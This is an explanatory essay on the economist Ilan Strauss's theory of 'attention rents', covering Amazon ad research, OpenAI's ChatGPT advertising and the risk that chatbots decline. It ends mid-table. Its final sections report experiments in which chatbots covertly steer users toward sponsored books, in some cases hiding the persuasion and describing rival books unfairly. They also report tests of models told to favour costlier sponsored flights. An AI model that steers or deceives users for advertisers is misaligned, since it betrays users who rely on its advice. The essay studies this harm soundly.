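# Ilan Strauss on advertising in AI chatbots and the risk of enshittification

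## Attention rents: the theory and the evidence from Amazon

Enshittification is the writer Cory Doctorow's word for a pattern of decline in online platforms. A platform first serves its users, then favours the business customers who want to reach them, and finally extracts value from both. The economist Ilan Strauss has studied a narrower part of this problem, which is how a platform can raise its profit by showing people worse results than it could. With the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly and the economist Mariana Mazzucato, he developed a theory of how this happens and looked for evidence of it in Amazon's product search. Strauss and various co-authors have since warned that AI products could decline in the same way.

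Strauss comes from South Africa and earned an economics doctorate from the New School for Social Research in New York in 2020. Strauss took a post at University College London's Institute for Innovation and Public Purpose in 2021 and led its research on the digital economy from June 2022 to May 2024, including a project on "algorithmic rents" funded by the philanthropic firm Omidyar Network. Since June 2024, Strauss and O'Reilly have directed the AI Disclosures Project, which works on corporate disclosure and open technical standards for AI. The project began at the Social Science Research Council in New York and was leaving it in early 2026. Strauss is also an honorary fellow at University College London and a visiting professor at the University of Johannesburg.

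### How a platform earns attention rents

Economic rent, in this literature, is profit above what a competitive market would allow, earned from control of something scarce. O'Reilly's *Rising Tide Rents and Robber Baron Rents* traces such income to unequal ownership, information or power, and separates rents that benefit society as a whole from rents that mostly benefit people who already have power. The distinction matters because successful inventors earn rents too. *To understand the risks posed by AI, follow the money* (O'Reilly, 2024), an article about the group's research, draws on the economist Joseph Schumpeter's argument that unusual profits from innovation can be good for society, and acknowledges that the large platforms got ahead by building better algorithms. It objects to what they did later, when they charged their suppliers rising fees and gave nothing of similar value in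 return.

Attention is the scarce resource on a platform. Strauss (2024) takes this point from Herbert Simon in a set of conference slides, *Can advertising on Amazon create harms?* Simon observed in 1970 that a wealth of information leaves people short of attention. An attention rent is the rent a platform earns by using its control over what users see to direct their attention to whatever makes the platform money. O'Reilly told the Rockefeller Foundation in 2023 that the idea grew out of work with Mazzucato on markets where users pay nothing. In these markets, the platform collects excess time and attention from users and turns it into money on the other side of the market.

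O'Reilly, Strauss and Mazzucato set out the full theory in *Algorithmic Attention Rents* (2024), published in the peer-reviewed journal Data & Policy. The theory starts from users' limited ability to compare options. Amazon lists far more products than anyone could inspect, so shoppers rely on its ranking. For a long time this works well for them because the algorithm puts good products near the top. Shoppers learn that the first few results are usually worth a click, and eventually they click there out of habit. Simon called this kind of behaviour satisficing, which means taking an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one.

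Once a company can no longer grow as fast by serving more people, it looks for more profit from the people it already serves. It has full control over the top of the results page, so it starts selling those places. Shoppers keep clicking on the top results, though the products there may now be more expensive or a worse match. Sellers also lose, because they now have to pay for positions that good products used to earn through quality and reputation. They pass some of that cost on to shoppers through higher prices.

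In the law-journal article *Amazon's Algorithmic Rents*, Strauss, O'Reilly and Mazzucato (2024) argue that a platform may keep its customers even when it fills its pages with poor results. Shoppers who rely on the ranking to learn what is for sale may go on clicking inferior results simply because the platform put them first. Many antitrust scholars would expect such a platform to lose its customers, because "competition is just a click away" and shoppers can compare prices and change shops at almost no cost. Strauss, O'Reilly and Mazzucato reply that this reasoning assumes well-informed shoppers who always look for the best option. They therefore define dominance in terms of information: a platform is dominant when it can disregard much of what it knows about the products on offer and still make a profit.

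A hypothetical example illustrates the mechanism. Suppose three products are worth 10, 8 and 6 to a shopper, and the first, second and third places on the page draw 60%, 30% and 10% of clicks, regardless of which products are in them. The organic order ranks products by their estimated value to the user, with no paid placement. In that order, the average click is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.0. If the platform sells the top place to the seller of the product worth 6, the other two move down and the average click is worth 0.6 × 6 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 8 = 7.4. The shopper loses an average of 1.6 per click, or nearly 18%, and may not notice because all three products are still on the page.

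The seller of the best product has dropped from 60% of clicks to 30%, so it has a reason to bid for the top place. If that bid wins, the page looks the same as it did before the platform sold anything, and the average click is worth 9.0 again. But the seller now pays for clicks that used to be free. If the seller raises the product's price to cover the payment, the shopper is worse off even though the ranking is perfect.

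Doctorow discussed the theory in Pluralistic's *Big Tech's "attention rents"* (November 2023), when it was still a working paper. His own account is broader. It attributes the decline of platforms to their market power, the ease with which a digital business can change its rules, and weak regulation, and it treats attention rents as one form of extraction among many. Another is Uber's practice of varying the pay it offers to individual drivers. Doctorow also points out that when a feed or a results page is bad, regulators cannot easily tell whether the company is failing to guess what users want or is making money by ignoring it. O'Reilly, Strauss and Mazzucato partly address this problem by using the platform's own organic ranking as the yardstick. If Amazon's algorithm would have ranked a product twentieth but it appears second because its seller paid, a failure to guess what users want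 does not explain the placement.

### What the Amazon studies found

Amazon is convenient for applying that yardstick because it shows organic and sponsored results side by side. *The Welfare Effects of Sponsored Product Advertising* (Yu, 2024), an independent Stanford study, describes a typical desktop page as having 60 places, about 12 of them sponsored, most commonly including the first four. Sellers bid for search terms in an auction. In simplified form, the highest bidder gets the first sponsored place and pays the second-highest bid for each click, whether or not a sale follows. Amazon's advertising revenue grew from less than $3 billion in 2016 to $47 billion in 2023.

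In *Behind the Clicks*, Rock, Strauss, O'Reilly and Mazzucato (2024) analysed the results of more than 2,000 searches on Amazon's marketplace. For the three most-clicked products in each search, they estimated how far clicks were explained by price, relevance and position, adjusted for its prominence on the screen. Prominence and relevance both predicted clicks strongly. But shoppers responded less to relevance and price within the five most prominent positions, four of which were typically filled by advertisements. The most-clicked sponsored products were on average 17% more expensive than their organic counterparts, and Amazon's own algorithm ranked them 33% lower.

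So the fixed click shares in the illustration exaggerate the effect of position, since shoppers still respond to the product and its price. The exaggeration is smaller near the top of the page, where the ads are.

Strauss drew wider conclusions when presenting *Amazon's Algorithmic Rents* at a competition conference in May 2024. According to his slides, information on Amazon's marketplace gets worse mainly because advertising displaces prominent organic results. The harms to users listed there are longer searches, poorer quality and choice, less relevant results and higher prices. Some of these harms cannot be established from clicks alone. Showing that shoppers search for longer or end up with worse products would require data on how long they looked and what they bought.

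Amazon rejects the research. In a statement that O'Reilly prints in full, a spokesperson said the work "misrepresents and overstates the limited data it uses". The company says that it clearly marks advertisements as sponsored, that it considers relevance, popularity, price and delivery speed when mixing them with organic results, and that sellers are free not to buy them. The spokesperson added that independent sellers' sales are growing faster than Amazon's own, and that many of its advertising services do not appear in the store.

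The last two points weaken one piece of the evidence. O'Reilly's article notes that in the last quarter of 2023 Amazon's online sales grew by 9% year on year, its revenue from services to sellers by 20% and its advertising sales by 27%, and treats the difference as a sign of rent extraction. But if independent sellers are growing faster than Amazon's own shop, the total fees they pay will grow faster than its sales even if Amazon doesn't raise its rates. The reply is weaker on the search results, because it gives no competing figure for the price gap or the ranking gap, and a "Sponsored" label does not help much if people click at the top of the page out of habit.

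### Whether shoppers are worse off

The data can fairly be called "limited" in one respect, because Rock and colleagues observed the marketplace without changing anything in it. Such data can show that the most-clicked advertisements cost more and rank lower, and that prominent products get more clicks, but they are less useful for establishing why. Sellers may bid most for the products they expect people to want, so some of the apparent effect of position could come from an appeal that the researchers could not measure. A more expensive product may also be a better one. The sample also covers only the most-clicked products, so it leaves out the advertisements that shoppers ignored.

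The evidence for the price gap itself looks strong. Yu collected the results for several thousand popular search terms six times a day over two months in 2022, for a total of more than a million searches. The top sponsored products were 16% more expensive than organic ones. Yu also estimated that sponsored products were worth less to shoppers, on average, than organic products in similar positions. Many sponsored products cost their sellers less to supply, but the advertising payments outweighed that saving. These findings are close to what the theory of attention rents predicts.

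The effect on welfare is less clear. Yu modelled shoppers, sellers and the platform, and simulated an Amazon in which organic listings replace every advertisement. If Amazon kept its commission (the percentage it takes of each sale) unchanged, consumer surplus, or what the goods are worth to shoppers beyond what they pay, would rise by 12.6% and sellers' profits by 14.1%, while Amazon's revenue would fall by 14.8%. But without advertising, Amazon would have more reason to raise its commission. At present, a higher commission squeezes sellers' margins, so they bid less for advertising, which discourages Amazon from raising it. In the simulation, Amazon raises its commission by 4.7 percentage points, leaving shoppers 4.3% and sellers 8.4% worse off than they are now.

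Those figures are consistent with Amazon earning rents. They suggest that a company with this much control over its sellers could collect the money in another way. But they also mean that a 17% price difference does not directly measure the harm to shoppers.

Advertising can also correct mistakes in the organic ranking, which complicates the yardstick. In the illustration, suppose the product that the platform values at 6 is new, has no reviews, and is really worth 12. The organic order then gives the shopper 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.1 × 12 = 9.6 per click. If the new product's seller buys the top place, this rises to 0.6 × 12 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 8 = 11.0. Yu found only a moderate correlation between organic rank and a product's value to shoppers in most markets, and that advertising did more good where products were newer and more varied. But in nearly 40% of markets, removing advertising would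 benefit shoppers even after the rise in commission.

Yu infers what a product is worth from what people choose, which assumes that shoppers accurately judge the products they consider. Strauss and colleagues would not accept that assumption. If shoppers choose a product partly because it appears at the top, Yu's model will count some of Amazon's influence over them as their own preference. Yu acknowledges the problem and reports that the findings broadly hold when the assumption is partly relaxed. Still, this is probably the central disagreement between the two lines of work, and more data on clicks will not resolve it.

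An experiment can separate the effect of advertising from the effect of which products sellers choose to advertise. Columbia Business School's *Online Shopping Insights* (2025) describes one by Vibhanshu Abhishek, Kinshuk Jerath and Siddhartha Sharma on Flipkart, a large online marketplace. For eight days they randomly divided about 1.2 million users into three groups and varied the position and number of ads each group saw, with ads making up between 16% and 26% of search results. Shoppers behaved no differently when as many as one listing in four was sponsored. Sponsored listings did better than organic ones in clothing and shoes but did poorly in electronics.

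The business school presents this as evidence that sponsored listings improve the buying experience. The result for clothing gives that some support, since an algorithm has trouble ranking things that are hard to describe. The lack of any change in behaviour could mean that the extra advertisements did no harm, but people who trust a ranking out of habit would also carry on as before, at least for eight days. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and because it was run on Flipkart, its results may not apply to Amazon.

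The evidence on sellers consists largely of fee estimates and accusations. Michigan Public's *A theory why the internet is going down the toilet* (2025) reports Doctorow's claim that Amazon's fees take 45 to 51 cents of every dollar a seller earns there, a figure from the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, an advocacy and research group. The figure includes all fees, so it does not measure attention rents. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon in 2023, alleging among other things that the company replaced relevant organic results with paid ads and deliberately increased the number of irrelevant ads. According to Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*, Amazon and the FTC have been arguing over whether a trial can begin in late March 2027.

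On 31 August 2026 the FTC (2026) and 22 states brought another suit against Amazon, this time over the price of its advertisements. They allege that Amazon secretly overcharged advertisers by more than $20 billion, as Law360's *FTC, AGs Say Amazon Pocketed $20B With Fraudulent Auctions* reports. If the allegation is true, sellers paid too much even by the auction's own rules. The theory of attention rents concerns a different wrong, which could occur even in an honest auction.

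Strauss has been cautious about the legal side. In the 2024 slides, he asks whether the harms are related to market power, says it is unclear whether excessive advertising is always anti-competitive, and doubts that more competition would cure many of the harms found online. The group does not want Amazon to stop selling advertisements. O'Reilly writes that an appropriate amount of advertising can help lesser-known products with competitive offers find buyers, but that it becomes a way to extract rent when it almost entirely displaces the best organic results. In Yu's simulations, shoppers and sellers generally did better with some sponsored places than with none, but the best number for either group was lower than the number Amazon was showing. Yu suggests that a cap would serve them better than a ban.

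## The argument that chatbots may follow the same path

The theory of attention rents is not specific to shopping, and the group began applying it to AI almost two years before ChatGPT carried advertisements. The April 2024 article that O'Reilly published, on following the money, starts from David Collingridge's argument that predicting the risks of a new technology is nearly impossible. The article accepts this for technical risks but argues that people can foresee the danger when a company can profit from using its AI model in ways that hurt the public, because businesses have always exploited scarce resources they control.

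In *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2025) contrast the fear of a runaway superintelligence with a view of AI as an ordinary commercial technology, and argue that market competition, rather than rogue models, drives the risks companies should disclose. Their precedent is social media, which began by connecting people but came to trap their attention once companies had to make money from it. In *AI Markets Not Models*, a description of a May 2026 podcast episode with Strauss, Mirabelli reports a similar view that the bigger risks lie in the market, including in how companies optimize AI products for engagement. The warning about chatbots doesn't depend on this contrast, since market competition and rogue models could both pose real risks.

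Rufus Rock, the lead author of the study of clicks on Amazon, gives the most concrete version of this argument. It appears in *Are LLMs the Best That They Will Ever Be?*, a November 2025 guest post on Asimov's Addendum, the newsletter that Strauss and O'Reilly run. LLMs, or large language models, are the systems behind chatbots. Rock wanted a candle that smelled somewhere between a pine forest and an old bookshop, and ChatGPT suggested five good ones. Rock argues that this kind of search is so pleasant because the need for profit has not yet distorted it, and that the product may get worse even as the technology improves.

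No single text sets out the whole argument, but together they support this reconstruction:

1. People can foresee harms that arise from a company's incentives, even when they cannot foresee what its technology will do.
2. AI companies will need to earn more from their users than they do now.
3. They can earn more by steering, which means shaping an answer so that the user moves towards what profits the provider or an advertiser.
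4. Users will often fail to notice the steering.
5. Many users who do notice will stay, because leaving has a cost.

One objection to the claim about foresight is that Amazon, Google and Facebook make the pattern look more regular than it is. Rock's own counterexample is Wikipedia, which dominates its market without exploiting anyone. But Wikipedia is a nonprofit that relies on volunteers, so it fits the idea that incentives matter. The history gives good reason to expect pressure on AI companies, but it is much weaker evidence of how they will respond, which depends on the other four premises.

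### From a ranked list to one answer

In the three-product example, shoppers lost an average of 1.6 per click when the top place was sold. If a chatbot recommends one product and the user takes it, an honest recommendation is worth 10 to the user. A user steered to the product worth 6 therefore loses 4.

The same numbers show why people might still prefer the chatbot. If the provider steers a share *p* of its answers, the average answer is worth 10 − 4*p*. This stays above 7.4, the value of a click on the page with a sold top place, until *p* reaches 65%. If the provider steered half of its answers, users would lose an average of 2 per answer but still do better than on that page.

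Real chatbots often give several options, as Rock's did, and users can ask for more. Even so, users see only part of the material behind an answer. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025), by Strauss and four co-authors, measured the attribution gap, the difference between the relevant web pages an AI system reads to answer a question and those it cites. The average answer from Google's Gemini or Perplexity's Sonar left about three relevant websites uncited. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a tiny gap, but the study attributes this to what OpenAI's logs disclose rather than to better citation. These figures concern credit for websites and are not evidence of commercial bias, but they suggest that users would struggle to check a recommendation against the alternatives.

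Advice and advertising are also harder to tell apart in a chatbot's answer. An advertisement on Amazon has a specific place on the page, so the company can label it and researchers can count it, but commercial influence on a chatbot can affect the wording of the whole answer. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge gives the hypothetical example of a character in an AI-written story who drives a 2026 Ford, and expresses doubt that anyone could prove the car was an advertisement.

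Someone other than the provider may be responsible for the influence. Rock describes marketers filling forums and review sites with AI-written chatter, which chatbots treat as honest opinion. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (2026), a paper on the business of getting content into AI answers, proposes a label on any answer whose sources show commercial ties, such as affiliate links or sponsorship tags. Such labels would identify sponsorship that a website declares, but not a fake review or a preference that the provider had trained into the model.

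A chatbot can also draw on what a user has told it before. Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Open Protocols Can Prevent AI Monopolies*, give examples of personal details that ChatGPT's memory stores, such as "has a child" or "diagnosed with ADHD". Such details help a provider find the product worth 10, but they could also help it judge which users would accept the product worth 6.

### Who pays for the answers

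Advertising is not the only way to fund a chatbot, since subscribers and business customers pay for good answers and can cancel if they stop getting them. Rock accepts part of this objection. In the post, Rock counts monthly fees among the advantages of today's chatbots and says that Anthropic may become profitable sooner than OpenAI because it concentrates on business customers.

But most people don't pay. In *Of course they're putting ads in AI*, Kim (2026) estimates that 5–10% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users have a subscription, or 40 to 80 million people. Most of the rest want help with things like emails and general questions, and Kim doubts that they would pay for answers when a free web search used to be good enough. *OpenAI's New Business Model* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that internal OpenAI documents projected a loss of $14 billion by the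 end of 2026. That is about $19 for each of the 720 to 760 million people who don't pay, an amount advertisers might well pay to reach them.

Charging businesses creates incentives of its own. *Our Anthropic IPO Christmas Wishlist* (2025), posted on Asimov's Addendum while Anthropic was still a private company, considers sales through an API, the interface that lets other companies' software use a model. A provider that charges by use could gain from training the model to prolong conversations or favour responses that lead to more use. The post calls on Anthropic to disclose any such optimization but offers no evidence that it occurs. A flat monthly fee creates the opposite incentive, because each extra question uses more of the provider's computing power, so the provider may save money by giving answers that require less of it.

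Neither temptation involves advertisers, and a business that measures its results has a fair chance of noticing either one. The objection therefore holds for much of the industry. The prediction is much more plausible for free chatbot users than for companies that buy coding assistants.

### Advertising and free access

People who can't or won't pay may get a good chatbot only if advertising funds it. Kim, who works at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that advertisements are the best way to bring an internet service to as many people as possible, and that many users find targeted ones useful. The firm invests in AI companies, and Kim's article ends by inviting anyone building advertising technology for AI to get in touch. The point about access is still a serious one, because even the product worth 6 may be better than anything a user would have found without help.

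Strauss and his co-authors do not oppose advertising as such, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears. A labelled advertisement beside an honest answer can pay for free access without changing the advice. Kim's argument supports this arrangement, and would support steering only if labelled advertisements could not raise enough money.

It is harder to say whether a company will keep to labelled advertisements. CIPPIC, a Canadian law clinic, argues that advertising brings in a second customer with more money, and that the developer then starts optimizing its users for the advertisers' needs. The University of Sydney's *OpenAI will put ads in ChatGPT* (2026) asks whether OpenAI's voluntary safeguards will hold once advertising is central to its business.

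Rock thinks a company can sometimes make more money by improving its product, and gives Amazon's shopping chatbot, Rufus, as an example. Amazon credits Rufus with $10 billion in extra sales and says customers who use it are 60% more likely to complete a purchase. The second figure is weak evidence, because people who ask about a product may already be closer to buying it. But a shop benefits when customers find what they want, so Amazon has a reason to keep Rufus helpful.

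Amazon also has a reason to hold Rufus back. Rock notes that Amazon's customers click 14 times on average before buying something, and many of those clicks could land on advertisements. A chatbot that cut the number to two would threaten advertising revenue of more than $60 billion. By January 2026 Rufus was showing more advertisements, according to Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026).

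### Trust and competition

If users catch a provider steering them, they may stop trusting it and then stop using it. This gives companies a strong reason to behave well, but only if users can detect the steering. Someone who buys the product worth 6 may be happy with it and never hear of the one worth 10.

Users' suspicions are also a poor guide to whether a chatbot's answers contain ads. Schneier on Security describes rampant speculation among users that they were seeing paid placements in ChatGPT's answers, after OpenAI had announced its advertising test but before the test began. If those users were mistaken, an honest provider can also lose trust.

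Researchers and rival companies can do some of the checking by asking a chatbot the same question thousands of times and looking for a pattern. Personalized answers make this harder, because a test account lacks a real user's history.

People may also notice a decline and put up with it. Rock cites internal Meta documents, from a court case the company won in 2025, in which Meta found that advertisements reduced the time people spent on its platform by around 7%. That is a small loss for a company that depends on advertising. The judge, however, found it unclear whether Meta had reduced the overall quality of its apps, because it had also added features and because the effect of advertisements depends on their relevance as well as their number.

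Competition should be a stronger check on chatbots than it was on Amazon, because a user can put the same question to a second chatbot in seconds. Moure and colleagues' own work strengthens this objection. They argued in mid-2025 that the leading models were becoming interchangeable, and pointed out that users of applications such as the search tool Perplexity could choose among models from different companies.

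Strauss has doubted that more competition would cure many online harms, and his article with O'Reilly blames competition for the risks of AI, yet the group's work with Moure recommends more of it. These positions are compatible if the effects of competition depend on its form. Companies that race to capture users may neglect quality once they have them, but they have to maintain it if users can easily leave. Rock compares this to a minimum wage, which stops firms from competing by paying very little and encourages them to invest in productivity instead.

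### Memory and open protocols

Memory could make it much harder for users to leave a chatbot provider. Suppose one provider has a long record of a user's tastes and can find a product worth 10 to them, while a rival without that record finds one worth 7 on average. The first provider can recommend a product worth 8 instead and keep even a user who knows about the steering. If it recommends one worth 6, that user will leave. More generally, a provider can steer an informed user by up to the amount the user would lose by switching, and that amount is likely to grow with every conversation.

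Moure and colleagues use "context" to mean this sort of information, along with project files and other data that make an AI system useful for a particular task. They say companies use it to lock people in by building memory into chatbots and by bundling chatbots with other products, as Google does with its office software. When they wrote, OpenAI did not let outside developers read a user's ChatGPT memories, even with the user's consent.

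Their answer begins with open protocols, shared technical rules that anyone may use. The main example is Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), which gives AI applications a standard way to request data and actions from other services. Connecting 10 applications to 20 services could take 200 separate integrations without a standard, but only 30 if each application and service adopts the protocol once. Small firms can then enter the market more cheaply, and users can switch models more easily.

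MCP only reaches the data that a service agrees to share, and a company that benefits from lock-in has little reason to share much. Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Protocols and Power*, therefore propose that the law require large platforms and major AI providers to open users' data to approved developers for free, with the user's consent. European banks already have to share account data in a similar way. Users could keep their AI memory in a store of their choice, and each chatbot would read from it and add to it. If companies refused to cooperate, regulators could explore treating the forced use of a company's own memory store as illegal tying, which means requiring customers to take one product to get another.

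Opening up this data has risks. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, has criticized open banking on security grounds, and a record of someone's conversations with a chatbot may be more sensitive than a bank statement. *Protocols and Power* proposes a barrier between intimate conversations and advertising, a right to delete memories, and a private mode that turns on by default for sensitive questions. The barrier might do more against steering than portable memory, because it limits how the current provider can use what it knows. Portable memory makes it easier to switch providers, which doesn't help a user who has seen no reason to switch.

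Open standards may not be enough to keep a market competitive either. Moure and colleagues acknowledge that Google came to dominate email and browsers even though email and the web run on open protocols. Anthropic gave MCP to a new foundation in December 2025, but *How to Prevent Open Standards from Getting Captured Again*, from Asimov's Addendum, opens with the concern that one company's implementation could still become the default.

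O'Reilly's *Why Open Source Matters for AI* (2026) calls the foundation a partial guarantee of independence and praises smaller developers' work on portable memory. But it also says that with each new version, the leading companies move more of a product's behaviour into the model's weights, the numbers set during training, where outsiders can neither see nor change it. An open protocol would not reveal steering that a company had built into the weights.

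### What would count against the prediction

Rock says only that today's models "might be" the best they will ever be and gives no date, so a few good years would not refute the claim. The claim could mean that chatbots will become worse than they are now, or that they will become worse than their providers could make them. Rock's title suggests the first reading, but the theory of attention rents requires only the second. A chatbot in 2030 could give much better advice than one in 2025 and still steer its users.

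The second reading is easier to test. Researchers could put the same shopping questions to the free and paid versions of a chatbot whose provider has relied on advertising for several years, and have independent judges assess the recommendations. If the free version recommended products as cheap and suitable as the paid version did, and the judges found few better products that both had missed, this would be strong evidence against the claim that financial pressure leads to steering. If users with years of stored memories left soon after learning that the answers had got worse, that would cast serious doubt on the claim about lock-in. And if subscriptions and business sales came to cover the cost of free use, much of the financial pressure would be gone.

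More labelled advertisements or bad recommendations would be weak evidence that chatbots were following the same path. The advertisements could leave the advice unchanged, and a bad recommendation could come from a planted review or an ordinary mistake. The AI Disclosures Project warns in *Open, Participatory, Governable AI Markets* that, without access to the figures companies use to run their products, the public will not know that AI systems have begun to decline until it is too late. Without that access, a company that had resisted the pressure would also find it hard to prove that it had.

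## What chatbot deployments and experiments show

### Advertising in ChatGPT

On 16 January 2026, in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in the free version of ChatGPT and in the $8-a-month Go subscription. The test began on 9 February with logged-in adults in the United States. Within six weeks, annualized revenue from the test had passed $100 million, according to a Reuters report summarized in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Advertising to More Markets After US Pilot*.

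OpenAI then expanded the ads to other countries, including the UK, Brazil and Japan by mid-August and much of Europe later that month. On 31 August, in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), it reported that annualized revenue had reached $1 billion less than 200 days after launch. This figure projects recent revenue over a full year, so OpenAI had not yet earned that much. By 21 October the ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives a figure of 20,000 advertisers for late August.

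OpenAI's advertising business is still small compared with its costs. A billion dollars a year in ad revenue is about $1 per weekly ChatGPT user and about a fourteenth of the company's projected loss for 2026. OpenAI therefore has a strong reason to keep increasing ad revenue.

OpenAI promises that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers. It labels ads as sponsored and separates them visually from the answer, and the first ones appeared below it. Advertisers receive totals such as views and clicks, but not users' conversations. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI also said it would show no ads to users it believed to be under 18, or near sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health and politics.

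OpenAI says that independent answers, private conversations and user control will always remain. But it described the age and topic exclusions as rules for the test, and said it would expand as its safeguards matured.

ChatGPT's advertising has already changed. By May, US advertisers could also reach people who had not logged in (Digiday, *‘Expand thoughtfully’*). In October, OpenAI announced a visual format that appears while ChatGPT generates an image (*Building advertising for the way people use AI*, 2026). Schwartz (2026) reported in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads* in November that the format seemed to be live.

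OpenAI has also changed how it sells the ads. In February it said that when several advertisers matched a conversation, it would show the most relevant ad first. By October it was using a custom language model to interpret the conversation, run auctions and serve the ads, as Osmundson (2026) describes in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*. Most campaigns now bid for clicks or for outcomes such as sales. These changes don't break the promise about answers, but they give OpenAI more financial incentive to break it, because an answer that made users more interested in an advertised product could now bring in more money.

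OpenAI reported in March, without giving figures, that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that users rarely dismissed them. Even with figures, these measures would be weak evidence of whether the answers were independent, since users may not notice steering. Few dismissals could mean that people find the ads useful or that they ignore them. This record contains no evidence that OpenAI has broken its promise.

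OpenAI's main rivals have taken different positions on advertising, though these could change. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it would keep Claude free of ads, an easier promise for a company that concentrates on business customers. Google has sold ads in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, since October 2024. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said there were no plans for ads in the separate Gemini chatbot.

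### What AI search takes from websites

Amazon's sellers bear part of the cost of attention rents, and the websites that supply material for AI answers may be in a similar position. Strauss and his co-authors examined this possibility in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, using 13,929 answers from March and April 2025. LMArena, a site where people compare two models' answers to the same question, collected the answers from 11 search-enabled versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar.

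To measure the attribution gap, the researchers counted each page in a system's search log once and ignored citations that led nowhere or did not match the log. Many answers had no gap at all, so they estimated the average in two stages:

expected gap = probability of any gap × average size of the gap when there is one

They applied this to a standard question about current affairs, with five search results and an answer of typical length. Sonar had a 99.3% chance of leaving at least one page uncited and an expected gap of 3.12 pages. Gemini's chance was lower, at 70.3%, but its expected gap was similar, at 3.04, which implies an average of about 4.3 uncited pages when there was a gap. GPT-4o had a 10.5% chance and an expected gap of 0.18.

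Comparing Sonar and Gemini at a fixed five search results hides a large difference in how many pages they use and cite. The median Sonar answer drew on ten pages and cited five. The median Gemini answer drew on four and cited none, and 92% of Gemini's answers contained no clickable citation.

The logs are the weakest part of the study, especially for OpenAI, whose tiny gap is probably due to incomplete logs. About 7% of GPT-4o's citations were missing from its logs, and the researchers saw far more website visits when they tried OpenAI's search through its ordinary interface. The study also counts an answer as having no gap if no search was recorded, which happened with 34% of Gemini's answers and 24% of GPT-4o's.

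Strauss and his co-authors call the gap a measure of exploitation, which is probably too strong for any single page. They assume that every page in a log was relevant, but five pages may repeat the same fact, and citing only one of them takes little from the other four. Their comparison of models on identical questions is more persuasive. The best version added about 0.45 citations for each additional page it read, and the worst added 0.19. Versions from the same company differed more from each other than the companies did, which suggests that providers could give more credit if they chose to.

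The gap may be connected to advertising but doesn't measure it, because ChatGPT carried no ads until the following year. Gaps were 76% larger for shopping and other commercial questions than for the rest. A shop that gets fewer free visits because a chatbot used its page without linking to it has more reason to buy an advertisement.

### How far a chatbot can steer shoppers

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested the effect of telling a chatbot to sell. They ran two preregistered studies, with predictions and methods recorded in advance, in which 2,012 regular ebook readers each chose a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. The software randomly marked one in five of the displayed books as sponsored, so people who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

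Choosing the sponsored books at random avoids a problem with the Amazon click data, where sellers may advertise products that people already want. The sponsored books were no more appealing than the others to begin with, so any large difference came from how the software presented them.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
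| Chatbot showing sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. Most participants noticed none. Only 22.3% of those who used the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, though those who did were usually right about which books it favoured.

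The search page result fits poorly with the theory of attention rents, which predicts that people will follow whatever is at the top. Putting sponsored books there raised their share by only 2.4 percentage points above chance, a difference that could easily be luck. Perhaps participants looked harder because they were choosing something to read and had no habit of trusting this site. If so, the experiment understates what a top position is worth on Amazon, and the finding that persuasion nearly tripled the rate overstates a chatbot's advantage over a real shop's search page.

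The share of participants choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 points lower with labels. This drop was not statistically significant, but the reported margins of error are wide enough to allow a drop of about 12 points, so labels may well have helped somewhat. Even a 12-point drop would have left nearly half of participants choosing a sponsored book. The comparison is also between two studies run a couple of weeks apart, so the researchers did not randomly assign people to the labelled or unlabelled version.

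One reason may be how the models persuaded. They praised the sponsored books, but they also attached caveats to the others or described them in a few flat words. These two tactics predicted a sponsored choice more strongly than any form of praise. The tactics were left to the models, so this is a correlation, but it suggests a weakness of labelling, since a label on the sponsored book does not warn the reader that a rival's description is unfairly dull.

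The experiment provides less evidence about harm. After choosing, participants could swap their book for $1, and between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant differences between the groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots created real conviction. But because the sponsored books were on average as good as the rest, being steered towards one did participants little harm. A real advertiser might promote something worse or more expensive. When participants learned which books the software had promoted, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each persuasion group, so some participants did mind being steered.

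### How models handle a conflict of interest

Steering also works only if the model follows instructions to do it. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models on simulated user requests. In most of the tests, the model acted as an assistant on a flight-booking site, with a system prompt (a company's standing instructions to a model) to favour three sponsoring airlines. The user wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai, and the model was given a sponsored flight costing $1,200 to $1,500 and an unsponsored one costing $500 to $699.

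The researchers drew on a linguistic theory of cooperative conversation and on US advertising law to define seven kinds of conflict. The table gives results for four of the models. The ranges cover different user profiles and settings for how much the model reasons before answering.

| What the model did | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude 4.5 Opus |
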